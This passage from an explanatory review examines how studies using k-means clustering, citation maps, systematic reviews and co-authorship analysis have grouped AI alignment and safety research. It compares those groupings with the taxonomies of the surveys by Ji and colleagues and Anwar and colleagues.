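- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment
- alignment foundations, about clarifying basic concepts
- tool alignment, about systems that only turn an input into an output, such as the language models of the time
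- AI governance
- value alignment, about learning what people want and stopping systems from acting against it

These clusters are now mainly of historical interest. The study appeared in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Language models now often work as agents, so much current research would fall under both agent and tool alignment.

In a forum version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues report that they were surprised to see arXiv publications falling in recent years. The decline was spurious, and they corrected the published data. They also concede that the number of clusters is partly subjective and that two similar texts need not belong to the same research agenda.

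### How clustering works

A program first turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It might count words or use a neural network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Another program then looks for groups of texts whose numbers are close together.

Kirchner and colleagues used a common method called k-means, in which the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The program picks k starting points as centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

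E = sum over all texts of (distance to the centre of the text's cluster)²

Suppose six papers use the word "reward" 1, 2, 5, 6, 20 and 21 times, and the program compares them on that count alone. The smallest possible E is about 403 with one cluster, 17.5 with two, 1.5 with three, and zero with six, because every paper then has its own cluster. Adding clusters never increases the smallest possible E, so we can't use E alone to choose the number of clusters.

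Kirchner and colleagues chose five clusters by the "elbow method", which means stopping when extra clusters bring much smaller improvements. In the example, this could mean choosing two clusters, because E falls most when the second is added. But someone who wanted narrower headings could reasonably choose three, since the third cluster removes over 90% of the remaining E.

The program doesn't name the clusters, so a person or a language model has to read some of the texts and choose a label. A cluster full of the words "human", "preference" and "reward" could be called "learning from feedback" or "value alignment", and the choice would affect which survey the cluster seemed to support.

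Some clustering methods determine the number of clusters automatically but require other choices. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested several ways of grouping the ideas in research papers. One method, which groups only ideas in crowded regions, initially left 62.8% of them without a cluster. Such methods tended to produce very few clusters unless the researchers simplified the embeddings first. Those clusters could score well on one quality test but still be useless as headings.

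The 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* tried automated clustering too, and reports that it "wasn't very good". An attempt to have a language model revise the taxonomy had also gone badly. The review gives no figures, but its compilers knew the field well enough to recognise an unhelpful set of categories.

Lahiri, Hou and Sanyal (2025) provide more systematic evidence in *TAXOALIGN*. They extracted 460 taxonomies from human-written computer science surveys to test how closely language models could reproduce them. In a pilot study, simply prompting a model gave headings far from the human ones. For example, a survey on generating images of people divided methods into data-driven, knowledge-guided and hybrid, while the model suggested headings such as "3D Models and Mapping" and "Data and Annotation".

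Lahiri and colleagues developed a method that did better than existing ones. But their test measures agreement with one group of human authors, not whether the categories are good. By the same standard, Ji and colleagues' taxonomy would be a poor match for Anwar and colleagues' taxonomy.

### Maps based on citations

Citations show which earlier work researchers build on, even when they use different words for the same subject. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a map in which CSET had grouped scientific papers by their citations. Toner and Acharya looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn its objective from people).

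A keyword search produced 42 clusters of papers. The researchers read titles to narrow these to 13, then estimated how much of each was relevant and kept eight, containing 15,197 papers in total. Robustness seemed the most cohesive of the three subjects. Its largest cluster had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail.

That cohesion depends partly on how Toner and Acharya defined the subject. They searched for "adversarial example" but not "distributional shift", which they considered too common in machine learning to be useful. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* searched for the words "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" themselves and found papers scattered widely across AI research. Attacks and defences therefore form a recognisable group, but robustness in the broad sense that Ji and colleagues use probably does not.

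Reward learning fit less well. All three of its clusters belonged to research on how people and robots interact, and much of the work seemed to have purposes other than alignment, such as making robots more responsive to their users. A survey can put this research under alignment because the methods are relevant, even if the researchers thought of themselves as working on robotics.

Toner and Acharya also found a mixed cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, grouped by citations. Its most cited works included both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues wrote to turn philosophical worries into engineering problems, and Ray Kurzweil's popular, speculative book *The Singularity Is Near*.

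These clusters were not very stable. By the time the brief appeared, CSET had updated its map and the original clusters no longer existed, though each had a fairly similar replacement. Estimates of relevance were also uncertain. The brief gives two figures for the same reward-learning cluster, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix.

The size of the field also depends on how it is defined. Toner and Acharya suggested that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. *The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), put it at 2%, with about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The report's prominent clusters included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which Toner and Acharya had not looked for. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that its staff had to write their own definition because no standard one existed.

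### A review of peer-reviewed safety research

A systematic review sets its search rules in advance so that others can repeat the search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers found through the citations of 11 influential works. They screened 2,783 candidates and kept 383.

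They then mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters. One was about people and society, including trust and accountability. The others were safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and adversarial attacks. When they read the papers and sorted them by risk, the largest of eight groups was about noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data.

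Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is broader than existential risk and continues an older tradition of engineering safety. Their review supports the claim about breadth but is weaker evidence about which subjects dominate. A search for "robust" will find many papers on ordinary classifiers whose authors may not have considered themselves safety researchers. The review also left out forum posts and most preprints, where much alignment research first appears, and its search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the language-model research that later surveys cover.

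The eight groups of risks also build on an earlier classification by DeepMind, so they are not an independent test of hand-made categories. They are still informative about safe exploration, which had a substantial literature of its own but has no heading in the main language model surveys.

### Papers about language models

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) studied more recent work from the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology. It began with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025. Keyword searches, clustering and three human readers reduced these to 281 papers on what makes a model's behaviour socially desirable.

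The readers labelled each paper by its goal for aligning a model. The most common label was "underspecified", used when the abstract didn't make the goal clear. Safety was also common, and culture, bias and fairness formed medium-sized groups.

Dönmez and Falenska also clustered the abstracts automatically and combined the ten resulting clusters into seven broader groups. The first group, on optimising for preferences, had 75 papers. The clusters mostly agreed with the human labels. Differences often arose because authors used words such as "values" and "safety" in different senses, or because the algorithm grouped a paper by its method while the human readers labelled it by its target. As in surveys, a paper that uses RLHF to reduce sexism could reasonably go under either preferences or bias.

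*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) clustered AI papers from 2020 to 2025 and also separated preference alignment from safety. Preference alignment had passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Safety and robustness fell under other topics, which grew the fastest. Many papers that survey authors would call alignment research may therefore have little to do with one another.

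Research at AI companies is spread differently across categories. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 39% under improving human feedback, 24% under mechanistic interpretability, 13% under robustness and 11% under safety evaluations. The other seven categories had 11 papers in total, with none in multi-agent safety or the control of untrusted AI systems.

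Delaney and colleagues chose their categories before counting, so their figures measure how much work falls under each heading, not whether papers naturally group that way. They assigned each paper to the one category that fit it best and could count only published papers. For instance, DeepMind had published research on interactions between AI systems, but none that Delaney and colleagues judged to be specifically about safety.

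### Safety and ethics: one field or two?

The surveys by Ji et al. and Anwar et al. treat some AI ethics work, such as research on fairness and bias, as part of alignment or safety. *AI safety* (2020), an earlier quantitative study, also classified ethics and policy as branches of AI safety. But researchers who work on ethics seldom write papers with those who work on alignment or safety.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It labelled papers as safety, ethics or mixed by counting keywords, and labelled authors by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same group.

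They also measured how many co-author links separated one author from another. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. This is good evidence of some separation between the two groups, but not complete separation, since 51% of these authors had work matching both sets of keywords.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration therefore probably comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few people have very many co-authors, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

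Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and prominent laboratories and researchers. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged".

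Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't compare that number with one for any other pair of neighbouring fields. They also describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't distinguish refusal from a narrow subject. A paper on sparse autoencoders may simply have no reason to mention facial recognition.

The scoring was fairly subjective too. Agreement between the researchers' scores and the model's was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

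The same study found many shared subjects, including interpretability, distribution shift, governance and misuse. The fields overlapped most directly on human values. Of the 59 papers that engaged closely with both fields and integrated them, about 31% dealt with normative and moral reasoning and none dealt with adversarial robustness. Among the disengaged papers, the shares were 10% and about 20%. In terms of the RICE principles, the two fields seem to connect much more through ethicality than through robustness.

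### Which survey categories recur?

The table compares groups found by clustering with the nearest headings in the two largest surveys. The matches are interpretations, because none of these studies was designed to test either survey's taxonomy.

| Group of papers | Found by | Ji and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | Toner and Acharya; Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Distribution shift; assurance | Jailbreaks; poisoning |
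| Interpretability | Toner and Acharya; ETO | Assurance | Interpretability |
| Feedback and preferences | Toner and Acharya; Dönmez and Falenska | Learning from feedback | Finetuning |
| Human values | Kirchner and colleagues; Dönmez and Falenska | All four pillars | Values |
| Governance | Kirchner and colleagues | Governance | Governance |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | No heading for safe exploration | No heading for safe exploration |
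| Conceptual foundations | Kirchner and colleagues | Outside the four pillars | Left out |

The groups that recur mostly match individual headings within the surveys, not their top-level categories. None of the clusterings separated forward from backward alignment, or scientific understanding from methods. This doesn't show that those divisions are wrong, because clustering by text groups papers that use similar language. A paper that uses red teaming to test a model shares most of its vocabulary with one that uses red teaming to train it. Ji and colleagues separate the two by purpose, a difference that an algorithm could easily miss.

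Some of the agreement also comes from the methods used to group the papers. Roytburg and Miller took many of their keywords from the headings and introductions of surveys. Toner and Acharya derived their three subjects from DeepMind's division into specification, robustness and assurance, and from a list of research topics for a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy. If researchers use a survey's headings to decide which papers to collect, they are likely to find groups that resemble those headings.

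### Do taxonomies influence research?

A paper can cite a survey without using its categories. Dönmez and Falenska describe forward and backward alignment and the RICE principles but organise their own study by a different scheme. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite the survey by Anwar and colleagues for a point about multi-agent safety, not for its three categories. The *Shallow review* lists the Peking University survey as related work but doesn't use its pillars.

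There is better evidence that people sometimes use the categories. Delaney and colleagues name the surveys by Ji and Anwar and five other documents among the main sources for their 11 categories. They also consulted experts, so it is hard to tell how much any one survey contributed. Dung and Mai adopted the terms "forward" and "backward" more directly, as did Malomgré and Simoens, but both pairs changed the terms' meanings.

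Delaney and colleagues also show how a taxonomy could affect funding. They wanted to help funders avoid duplicating the companies' work, and they identified areas that might progress slowly without outside support: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it). Multi-agent safety could appear as a gap only because it had its own category. If they had put it under robustness, the lack of papers would have been much harder to notice.

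None of the studies described here tests whether a taxonomy changes what researchers study or what funders support. If a category grew after a survey appeared, that would be weak evidence of the survey's influence, because survey authors tend to give headings to subjects that are already growing. Researchers could test this better by comparing similar subjects that did and didn't get a heading, or by asking funders how they chose their priorities before and after reading a survey.
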